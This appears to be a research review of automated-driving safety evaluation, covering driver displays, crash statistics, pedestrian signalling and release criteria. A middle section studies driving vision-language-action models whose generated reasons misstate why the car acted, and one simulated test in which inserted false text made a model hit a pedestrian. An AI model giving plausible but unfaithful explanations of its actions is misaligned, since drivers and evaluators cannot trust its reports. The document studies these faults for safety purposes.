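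The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path raised their trust most. Statistical modelling suggested that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. This is plausible, but awareness was self-reported, and there were only 12 drivers per display if the groups were equal. These drivers also met several failures in one session, which gave them a reason to look for missing boxes. Someone whose car has drawn every box correctly for a year may stop looking. The gain in trust is not clearly a benefit, since the system was failing to detect people.

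*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) also reports mixed results, from a simulator experiment in which 64 people took over from a Level 3 system. An explanatory display did not make them significantly faster, but they steered more steadily, with 58% less deviation in steering angle. This is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve a takeover without speeding it up. The display also greatly increased trust before, during and after the task. The researchers suggest that it may have calibrated trust, but to show that, they would need to find that trust fell when the system was less trustworthy.

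*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers what the car was aware of made them switch off the automation less often and did not delay their takeovers. Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the ones that no longer happen were unnecessary. In Wang and Zhou's recordings from real roads, drivers often seemed to step in because the system was braking late, and a reassuring display could discourage those interventions.

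Displays on the windshield keep the driver's head up but can still take attention from the road. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* compared showing all the takeover information at once with adding the reason and the action step by step. People fixated on the display less often when the information came in steps, but this may be partly because there was less to read. They were watching recorded video with no car to control, so the effect of those glances on driving is unknown.

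Field studies have begun to supplement simulator studies. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) studied 144 people and automated vehicles in real traffic, recording brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, faces and voices. They criticise earlier research for relying on simulators and on people who are keen on technology. They measured emotions and experience, so their study does not show whether explanations improve takeovers.

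### A true statement can be a false explanation

The displays described so far report what the car has detected or plans to do. A vision-language-action model generates a sentence of reasoning and then a path for the car, so a carmaker could also show that reasoning on the dashboard. However, the reasoning may sound right and still have nothing to do with why the car acted.

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A pedestrian stands partly hidden between parked cars 40 metres ahead, and the model starts braking at 3 m/s² because of this person. The car would stop in 15² ÷ 6 = 37.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian. But the dashboard shows "Slowing for the van ahead". There is a van ahead, turning into a side street.

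The driver sees the van leave and concludes that the car no longer needs to brake. After one second, the car has covered 13.5 metres and slowed to 12 m/s. The driver presses the accelerator to cancel the braking and holds that speed. A second later the pedestrian steps out, 14.5 metres ahead. The driver takes another second to react, which leaves 2.5 metres. The driver then brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

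If the message had named the pedestrian, the driver would probably have let the car stop. With no message, the driver might have looked to see why the car was braking. The false explanation therefore adds to *h*, the crashes that wrong interventions cause.

An evaluator could easily miss the fault, because the van was there and the car sensibly slowed down. To expose it, the evaluator has to edit the images and run the model again. If the car still brakes with the van removed but not with the pedestrian removed, the pedestrian was necessary for the braking and the van was not.

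### Checking whether the words match the path

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from reasoning that merely improves driving. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the model gives the tree as its reason for changing lanes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the tree should make the car stay in its lane.

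A simpler check is whether the car does what the text describes. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One described keeping distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. The path matched the reason in 74 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, or about half of all 150 pairs.

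The researchers chose scenes for variety, so this share does not apply to ordinary driving. Unfortunately, the model did better on routine tasks, where a driver needs an explanation less. When it was following another vehicle, 40 of 52 reasons were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 when it was changing lanes.

A mismatch is still a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 paths that contradicted a reliable reason were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that flags mismatches automatically, though false alarms are common. The monitor also wouldn't flag the explanation about the van, because the car did slow down.

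### Changing the reasons and the scene

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the reasons themselves. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text with an altered version, and measured how far the path moved. Any new wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. They also blanked the cameras to see how much the path depended on the images. These are their average results for three models on the same set of real driving scenes:

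| Model | Path change when the text gives a different decision | Path change when the text is deleted | Path change when the cameras are blank | Stated left or right matches the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA usually went in the direction it stated, but deleting its reasons changed its path more than giving it a different decision did. Its stated direction and its path probably agree because both depend on the same images and navigation instructions. A driver reading its explanation would learn where the car was going but could not rely on it to learn why.

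The Alpamayo models matched their stated direction about as often as a coin toss would. This measure may be too harsh, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. Yu and colleagues point out that an ordinary curve can look like a sideways manoeuvre unless the evaluator measures it against the lane. For example, a car that moves slightly left within a lane that bends right will end up to the right of where it started.

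Manalu and colleagues also erased objects named in the models' reasons, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, which is encouraging, but the new paths did not always match them.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between text that matches a model's actions and text whose meaning affects them. The text and actions of ORION, another driving model, agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and distance. But the text influenced the car's path regardless of its meaning. When the researchers shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION brake, it braked just as much, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

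The meaning of the inserted text greatly affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made the model travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the model always stopped when no text was inserted, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials with text falsely stating that the road was clear. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

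Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the link between its reasoning and its driving as weak. They disagree partly because they tested different things. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to the model, which they acknowledge probably made it depend more on text. Manalu and colleagues compared the effect of the text with that of blanking every camera, which would make almost any effect look small. In their test, a different decision still moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half a lane. The text clearly affects this model's driving, but less than the images do.

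The trials with the pedestrian also show that faithfulness is risky, because a false sentence can cause a crash when a model acts on its own reasoning. A false sentence does no direct harm if the model ignores its reasoning, but then the explanations are worthless to the driver.

### Why plausible reasons are easy to produce

Developers often create training explanations by showing a language model what a human driver did and asking for the reason. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset and trained driving models with and without parts of it. Removing the reasoning barely changed the models' planning scores, while removing the car's speed, past movement and navigation data caused large drops. The models had learned to extend the car's recent motion and write a suitable reason to go with it.

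Rewarding a model for better explanations can make its explanations match its driving less well. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that when developers rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning scores rose, but the paths became less accurate and less consistent with the reasoning. The developers therefore added a separate reward for consistency. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from before and after this kind of training and found that paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

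One remedy is to take the reasons from the process that chose the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) does this by turning a rule-based planner's record of active constraints and safety checks into text for training another model. These reasons are accurate for the planner, but the model trained on them could still learn to drive without using them. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) examines an earlier step by having the same language model explain 100 scenes with and without the path that the driver later took. Comparing the two sets of explanations tests whether knowing the path helps the model find the real reason or only makes the path easier to justify.

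Carmakers should not show generated reasons to supervising drivers until those reasons pass tests in which researchers change the scene. The planned path is better to show because the driver can compare it with the road, provided the car follows it. Boxes around detected objects are useful too, but in an end-to-end system they also need testing, because they may come from a separate output that the planner does not use.

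### A trial that counts crashes

None of these experiments shows that explanations reduce crashes. The simulator studies make it plausible that a good display helps some drivers notice a missed hazard or take over more smoothly. No one knows whether the display would still help after a year of uneventful driving.

A manufacturer could test this with a randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for Tesla's updates, but with three groups of cars. One would keep the existing display, another would also show detected objects and the planned path, and the third would add generated reasons that had passed the tests described above. All three groups would have the same driving software and attention alerts, and the manufacturer would count every police-reported crash for a year.

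The trial would have to be large. If drivers use the system for 20% of their miles, as in the earlier example, and a display prevents a quarter of the crashes in those miles, total crashes fall by only 5%. At one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles and 12,000 miles per car each year, the trial would need about 150,000 cars in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting only crashes with the system on would cut this to about 27,000 per group, but would miss any crashes that resulted from drivers using the system more or less often.

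Continuous recordings from a smaller sample of cars, like those needed to estimate *m*, could give earlier answers. Researchers would also look for cases where drivers cancelled correct braking. They would check whether drivers intervened more readily in conditions where the system failed more often, which would be direct evidence of calibrated trust. Even if the trial had found a benefit, the manufacturer would have to repeat the faithfulness tests for each release, because generated reasons can change with every software update.

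## Pedestrian safety and how cars signal to people on foot

People on foot cannot see a car's dashboard, and nothing protects them if the car hits them. A good overall crash rate could hide a bad record with pedestrians, because most crashes involve only vehicles. Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists is, if anything, slightly better than its overall record. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues had data from only 50 million miles.

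| Crashes counted | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: pedestrian injuries | 7 | 93 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Waymo: cyclist injuries | 9 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| IIHS: police-reportable, pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| IIHS: police-reportable, cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The IIHS result for pedestrians is based on a single crash, so it is compatible with anything from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more. The cyclist ratio of 1.19 is weak evidence that the fleet is less safe than human drivers, because it is based on only three crashes. With two crashes, the ratio would have been 0.79, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or more 46% of the time.

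The two intervals for cyclists don't overlap, mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's benchmark implies about four times as many pedestrian crashes per mile as the IIHS benchmark, and nearly five times as many cyclist crashes. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Waymo gives the most weight to dense districts where many people walk and cycle.

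Applying the IIHS human rates to all 271.3 million miles gives about 23 expected pedestrian crashes and 14 expected cyclist crashes. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes would still be 69% below the human rate, a difference too large to be due to chance. Its 9 cyclist crashes would be only 34% below, which could be due to chance. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because it doesn't adjust for its cars driving in crowded areas. The benefit for pedestrians is therefore well supported, but the size of the benefit for cyclists depends on the adjustment for location.

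These counts include crashes regardless of fault. Across all the companies in the IIHS study, 20 police-reportable crashes involved a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist. The automated car was the striking vehicle in three of them. In the others, the person ran or rode into the car, or several vehicles were involved.

### The child in Santa Monica

Injury counts omit the circumstances of crashes like the one near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the street between it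 and a Chevrolet Suburban, which hid her from the Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and hit her with its front right corner.

NHTSA (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, which has video from the school and the car, places it in a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how much warning a driver had, because such a queue looks like ordinary traffic. But NHTSA also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard. That may matter for legal fault, but children often cross this way at drop-off time.

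In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo compares its car's impact speed of under 6 mph with 14 mph for a modelled human driver, and calls the reduction "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver." If both brake at 8 m/s², the car's impact speed is lower because it reacts about a quarter of a second sooner.

If the car had been travelling at 15.9 mph or less instead of 17 mph, and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian. For the same braking force and distance, the square of the initial speed minus the square of the final speed is constant. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the constant is 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. This relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, since the NTSB has not published one.

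The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it. The car was heading away from that zone and had apparently left it about two seconds earlier. Driving the next 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added 3.5 seconds, a short delay worth accepting outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that drivers should expect a child to appear from between cars at drop-off time. The arithmetic supports him, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers near schools, because many parents would also have been driving at 17 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the crash was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Two cases are too few to calculate a useful rate.

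### Cruise's decision after the impact

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against the signal, in a crosswalk at Market Street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission.

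| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software starts braking and steering to the right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops, having run over her |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |

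Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The car drove on because of two errors. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

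Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging. They received a three-second video after the car had begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024).

Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a collision, but staying put is safer when a person might be under the car. Blocking a lane for a few minutes does far less harm than dragging someone. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 units, Cruise said that the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

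Most of the tests described earlier would have missed this fault because they end at the first impact. A crash count would also miss it, since the incident counts as one crash whether or not the car moved again after hitting the woman. An evaluator should test what the car does after hitting a dummy, including when the dummy ends up on the ground where the sensors can barely detect it.

Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA (2025) reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians before closing its investigation and found five collisions, three with injuries. NHTSA's summary doesn't date the other collisions, so both statements may be true.

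### How people decide to cross

In most encounters between cars and pedestrians, one waits for the other. A pedestrian first has to judge whether the gap in traffic is long enough to cross. Walking across a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. A car 40 metres away arrives in 4 seconds at 10 m/s, which is enough time to cross, but in 2.7 seconds at 15 m/s, which leaves almost no margin.

If the gap in traffic is too short, pedestrians look for signs that the car is yielding. They are more likely to start crossing when a car stops farther back from the crosswalk, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). They also revise their decisions. Some step out and then retreat to the kerb, and in dense traffic many cross one lane at a time.

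Deceleration is most useful when it comes early. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a crosswalk at 10 m/s and will stop 5 metres short of it. If it brakes gently at 1.4 m/s², it has to start braking at once. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it can continue at full speed for another 1.8 seconds, during which the pedestrian cannot distinguish it from a car that isn't going to stop.

*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) explains that after judging the car's motion, pedestrians often look for confirmation from the driver. A glance or a wave suggests that the driver has seen them. A driverless car lacks this confirmation, but that may matter less than people expect. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reports that pedestrians still relied largely on the car's motion in trials with a "ghost driver", a person hidden in the seat so that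 the car looks empty.

People may also behave differently because they know a computer is driving. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. In another survey, of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated cars more were also more willing to cross. Both surveys asked about intentions, which may not match what people do in front of a moving car. If they do match, more people will step out in front of cars with a reputation for always stopping, and rely on them to stop.

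### What external signals change

An external signal is a light, text, sound or symbol that shows other road users what a vehicle is doing or is about to do. Researchers have tested light strips, displays, projected crosswalks and robotic eyes. Tran and colleagues found 620 publications on such signals from 2014 to 2025, most of them about pedestrians. They could not combine the results into one estimate because researchers measured different things in different ways.

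Signals make people more willing to cross. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), people chose what they would do in front of a fully automated car, with and without a signal. ("eHMI" is short for external human-machine interface, the researchers' term for an external signal.)

| Choice | Without a signal | With a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross immediately | 0.65% | 8.50% |
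| Cross when sure the car has detected them | 21.57% | 28.10% |
| Cross once the car slows | 21.57% | 21.57% |
| Cross in front once the car stops | 41.18% | 30.07% |
| Not cross at all | 7.19% | 5.23% |

The percentages fit a sample of 153 people, in which case the number who would cross immediately rose from 1 to 13. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the signal is right, because people who cross immediately rely on it alone. Waiting until the car has stopped would keep them safe even if the signal were wrong.

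A signal to pedestrians can do more harm than good even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pedestrians step out dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters without a signal, and that a correct signal halves this, preventing 1 case in every 20,000 encounters. Suppose also that 30% of people step out when the signal wrongly indicates that the car will yield. The signal then does more harm than good if it is wrong more than once in 6,000 encounters, because 0.3 ÷ 6,000 equals 1 in 20,000. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the signal is wrong, as well as how people respond when it is right.

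An accurate signal can also mislead pedestrians. Uber's car in Tempe detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so a light meaning "pedestrian detected" could have been on while the car failed to predict her path.

### One message, several readers

Most experiments test one pedestrian and one car. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to study how people cross a street with two lanes of automated cars. Its 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, each crossed 18 times. In every trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars displayed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), a description of their motion ("Braking" or "Driving"), or nothing.

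The cars travelled at 4 m/s, 4 seconds apart. If each was 4.5 metres long, the gap between two cars lasted 2.9 seconds, and walking across a lane takes 2.5 seconds. A participant who entered the non-yielding lane because a car in the other lane showed "Walk" therefore had only about 0.4 seconds to spare.

The signals distracted people from other traffic and sometimes misled them, mainly when a yielding car's signal in one lane encouraged them to cross in front of cars in the other. Descriptions of the car's motion were more distracting and took more mental effort than instructions, but instructions caused more misjudgments. This suggests a trade-off between making a message easy to follow and keeping people from following it when crossing is unsafe.

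The researchers classed participants as misled if they spent less time looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting than was normal in comparable trials without misleading signals. They recorded one form of this in 22.5% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often people crossed dangerously, since someone can look briefly and still judge the gap correctly.

The same problem arises when several pedestrians see one car. Suppose a car stops for someone at the near kerb and displays "Walk". A second person, at the far kerb, reads the same message and steps in front of a human-driven car coming the other way. "Stopping" would be safer than "Walk" because it is true for everyone who reads it and does not imply that other vehicles will stop. Tran and colleagues count 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, but only 14 on failures, misleading signals and overtrust.

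Children and people with impaired vision are most at risk from a poor signal. Young children may not be able to read text, and some people with impaired vision cannot see a light. A sound could help, but people nearby may not know which car it comes from or whom it is meant for. Only 11 of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed focus on differences in ability, including vision, and 30 on age. Ye and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which visual clutter made both adults and children miss more chances to cross, so adding lights and displays to every car could have the same effect. Results from 45 adults in their twenties are not good evidence that a signal works for young children.

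### Braking as a signal

Researchers still disagree about whether cars need external signals. The best argument for relying on the car's motion instead is that braking protects a pedestrian even if the pedestrian misunderstands it. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 7.1 metres to stop, whether or not it has a signal light on, but only 0.6 metres once it has slowed to 3 m/s.

Signals may still help when a car's motion is ambiguous. A car waiting at a crosswalk looks the same as one about to pull away until one of them moves. At night, headlights can make it hard to judge whether an approaching car is slowing. But when the motion is already clear, an extra signal may only confuse people, according to research that Ye and colleagues cite.

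Developers should therefore make the car brake early and stop well back from the crosswalk before they add a display. If they add one, it should not signal that the car is yielding until the car is visibly slowing. A later signal would save less time, but pedestrians could check it against what they see.

### Evidence from real streets

Tran and colleagues point out that virtual-reality studies tend to show clear benefits from signals, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. This may be because people in virtual reality have little else to look at and cannot get hurt. Only 10 of the publications in the review concern automated vehicles operating on real roads.

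*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes a test in Japan with a real automated vehicle. Over three days, participants decided whether to cross as the car approached for 8 seconds and then either stopped or drove past. Nobody crossed unsafely. But an experimenter operated the car's signal, so the test could not measure how often a car's own software would display the wrong message. The researchers also excluded people with impaired vision.

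*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses recordings of people crossing away from junctions in front of automated cars to model how pedestrians change speed from moment to moment throughout the crossing. This usefully adds to experiments that record only when people start crossing, because a pedestrian who steps out on a bad signal can still hurry or turn back.

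Companies have taken different approaches. Waymo has tried displaying messages on its cars' rooftop domes, Mercedes has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself, and most automated cars in China appear to have no dedicated signals. Regulators have so far focused on making sure new signals aren't confused with existing traffic signals.

### When someone is in the driver's seat

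Partial automation creates a different problem for pedestrians, because the person they make eye contact with may not be controlling the car. The driver may see them but wait for the system to brake, as many drivers in the Volvo experiment apparently did.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A driver who starts braking after 1 second, at 7 m/s², stops after 17.1 metres. A driver who waits one more second to see whether the car will react covers all 20 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at full speed, even though eye contact with this driver would have reassured the pedestrian just as much.

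Supervising drivers sometimes protect pedestrians, as the Tesla driver did by anticipating that the car would turn towards a woman at a crosswalk, but the safety driver in Tempe did not. Such cases cannot show which outcome is more common, and neither can the crash rates above, because Waymo's figures and the IIHS comparison cover only driverless cars. Cicchino's study of partial automation covered rear-end and lane-departure crashes. To find out whether partial automation protects pedestrians, researchers would need to compare pedestrian crashes per mile on the same city streets with the system on and off, and include crashes in which the driver took over just before impact.

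A light showing that automation is on would at least let pedestrians know not to trust the driver's gaze too much. But it could also encourage the risky crossings that people in the Australian survey said they would attempt.

### Do signals prevent injuries?

These studies measure willingness to cross, attention, understanding and trust, and none of them links external signals to fewer injuries. A signal could not have prevented either of the two crashes described above, since the girl in Santa Monica ran out from behind an SUV and another car threw the woman in San Francisco into the self-driving car's lane.

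Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians that counting injuries would take too long to show whether a signal works. Suppose Waymo switched on a signal in half of its cars, chosen at random, and the signal halved pedestrian injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the trial would have to run until the cars without the signal had been in about 45 crashes that injured pedestrians. At 7 such crashes per 271 million miles, each group would have to drive about 1.7 billion miles. The trial would take roughly 17 years at the 4 million miles a week that the fleet was driving in February 2026.

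Researchers could get an answer in months from a trial that counted close calls. Waymo's cars already record how pedestrians move, so its researchers could compare how often people step in front of a car that isn't yielding, how often they turn back, and how much time separates them from the next vehicle in any lane. The last measure would have to include human-driven cars, because a pedestrian who trusts a robotaxi's message may step into the path of a car whose driver never saw the message.

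## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release

Testing gives an evaluator results on simulated collisions, injury crashes per million miles, traffic violations per encounter and wrong answers from remote staff. No formula combines these results, so someone has to argue that together they justify putting the car on particular streets, and another person has to be able to check that argument.

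### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for writing one is UL 4600, first published in April 2020. The March 2023 edition added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL requires claims, argument and evidence that an "item" is acceptably safe. It defines the item as the vehicle plus all other support that contributes to safety, so the safety case should cover remote assistants too.

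Here is an invented fragment for the left turn:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this city, the car does not turn left into the path of oncoming vehicles |
| Argument | It could do so only by misjudging a vehicle's speed or position, or by accepting too small a gap, and tests show that both are rare enough |
| Evidence | 20,000 simulated turns without a collision |

Suppose the simulator gave the software the exact speed and position of every car, as the Michigan team's did. The 20,000 turns would then support the part of the argument about gaps but not the part about speed, so the company would also need to measure the car's speed errors, by day and at night. A reviewer can find missing evidence like this by asking which step of the argument each piece of evidence supports.

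UL 4600 gives developers long lists of topics to consider but sets no pass mark. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Phil Koopman as saying, "We're not standardizing the product." According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, the first edition also left out benchmarks for road testing and guidance on human supervision. Two companies could therefore both follow UL 4600 but release cars with very different crash rates.

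### Four standards for "safe enough"

The main claim of a safety case needs a standard, and there are four common candidates.

| Standard | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Compare crash rates with a human benchmark | The average includes drunk and reckless drivers |
| At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Compare responses with a reference driver | The result depends on the assumed reaction time and starting speed |
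| No unreasonable risk | Identify hazards and show that the remaining risk is below a threshold | Someone has to choose the threshold |
| No group of road users made worse off | Compare injury rates for each group | Small groups require a great many miles |

A system can easily pass the first and fail the last. These are invented injury rates:

| People injured per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Automated system | Change |
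|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 340 | 85 | 75% lower |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 20 | 50% lower |
| Cyclists | 20 | 35 | 75% higher |
| Total | 400 | 140 | 65% lower |

The company could truthfully advertise 65% fewer injuries while cyclists became much less safe. If each injury is a separate event, it would need about 3 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the overall reduction, but about 70 million for the same chance of detecting the harm to cyclists. An evaluator therefore has to test encounters with cyclists before release rather than rely on crash statistics to reveal the harm.

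The last standard also needs a fixed list of groups, because an evaluator who compares 20 groups at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears worse off when none is. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so it meets the standard for those three groups. These results do not separate children from adults, or people with impaired vision from others.

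A system can perform well on average and still have a serious fault, as the school-bus violations in Austin showed. Before release, the software should therefore also have to meet the careful-driver standard in each important situation, and the company should have to show that no major group is likely to be worse off.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

In September 2026, a safety post from Waymo referred readers to a paper on the criteria it uses to approve a release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve:

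| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts, compared with the reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers |
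| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile or success per encounter, for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
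| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can detect new dangers and suspend the service |

Waymo sets targets for each criterion before the evaluation, but no criterion is a formal gate that every release must pass. Senior staff weigh the results for all the criteria together. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event can still block a release, and has done so.

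At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the release. The board also decides in which conditions to release the software, how quickly to release it across the fleet, and what maximum mileage to set in each city. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company repeats this analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

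The criteria cover most of what an evaluator would want, and judging them together is sensible because no single test is reliable enough. But Waymo does not publish the full set of targets, the scores or the board's reasons. The people who review its safety case all work for the company, and are independent only in that they did not develop the methods they check. None of the twelve criteria is specifically about remote assistance, although several cover operations that include it.

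Waymo published this paper three months before the release it blames for the school-bus violations. The paper's criterion on traffic rules includes success per encounter, the measure needed to settle the dispute in Austin. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review tested for school buses and missed the fault, or never tested for them. An outside auditor with access to the targets and scores could find out without making them public.

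### What regulators require

In the United States, companies do not need federal approval of a car's driving decisions before releasing it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as designed mainly around human drivers. NHTSA's June 2026 brake proposal would require cars without pedals to meet the usual stopping distances, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the agency treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as a separate question. NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to deal with unsafe driving.

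NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in the same month. The SELF DRIVE Act, then before Congress, would direct the agency to write safety rules specifically for them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

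California is stricter. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Automotive Fleet reports that ordinary cars need 50,000 test miles in each phase and that the company must prepare a safety case. The rules also set qualifications and training for remote drivers and assistants. The mileage requirement is a very weak test because human drivers have only about 0.17 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles. A fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a 43% chance of having no such crash in that distance. The safety case therefore has to provide nearly all of the evidence.

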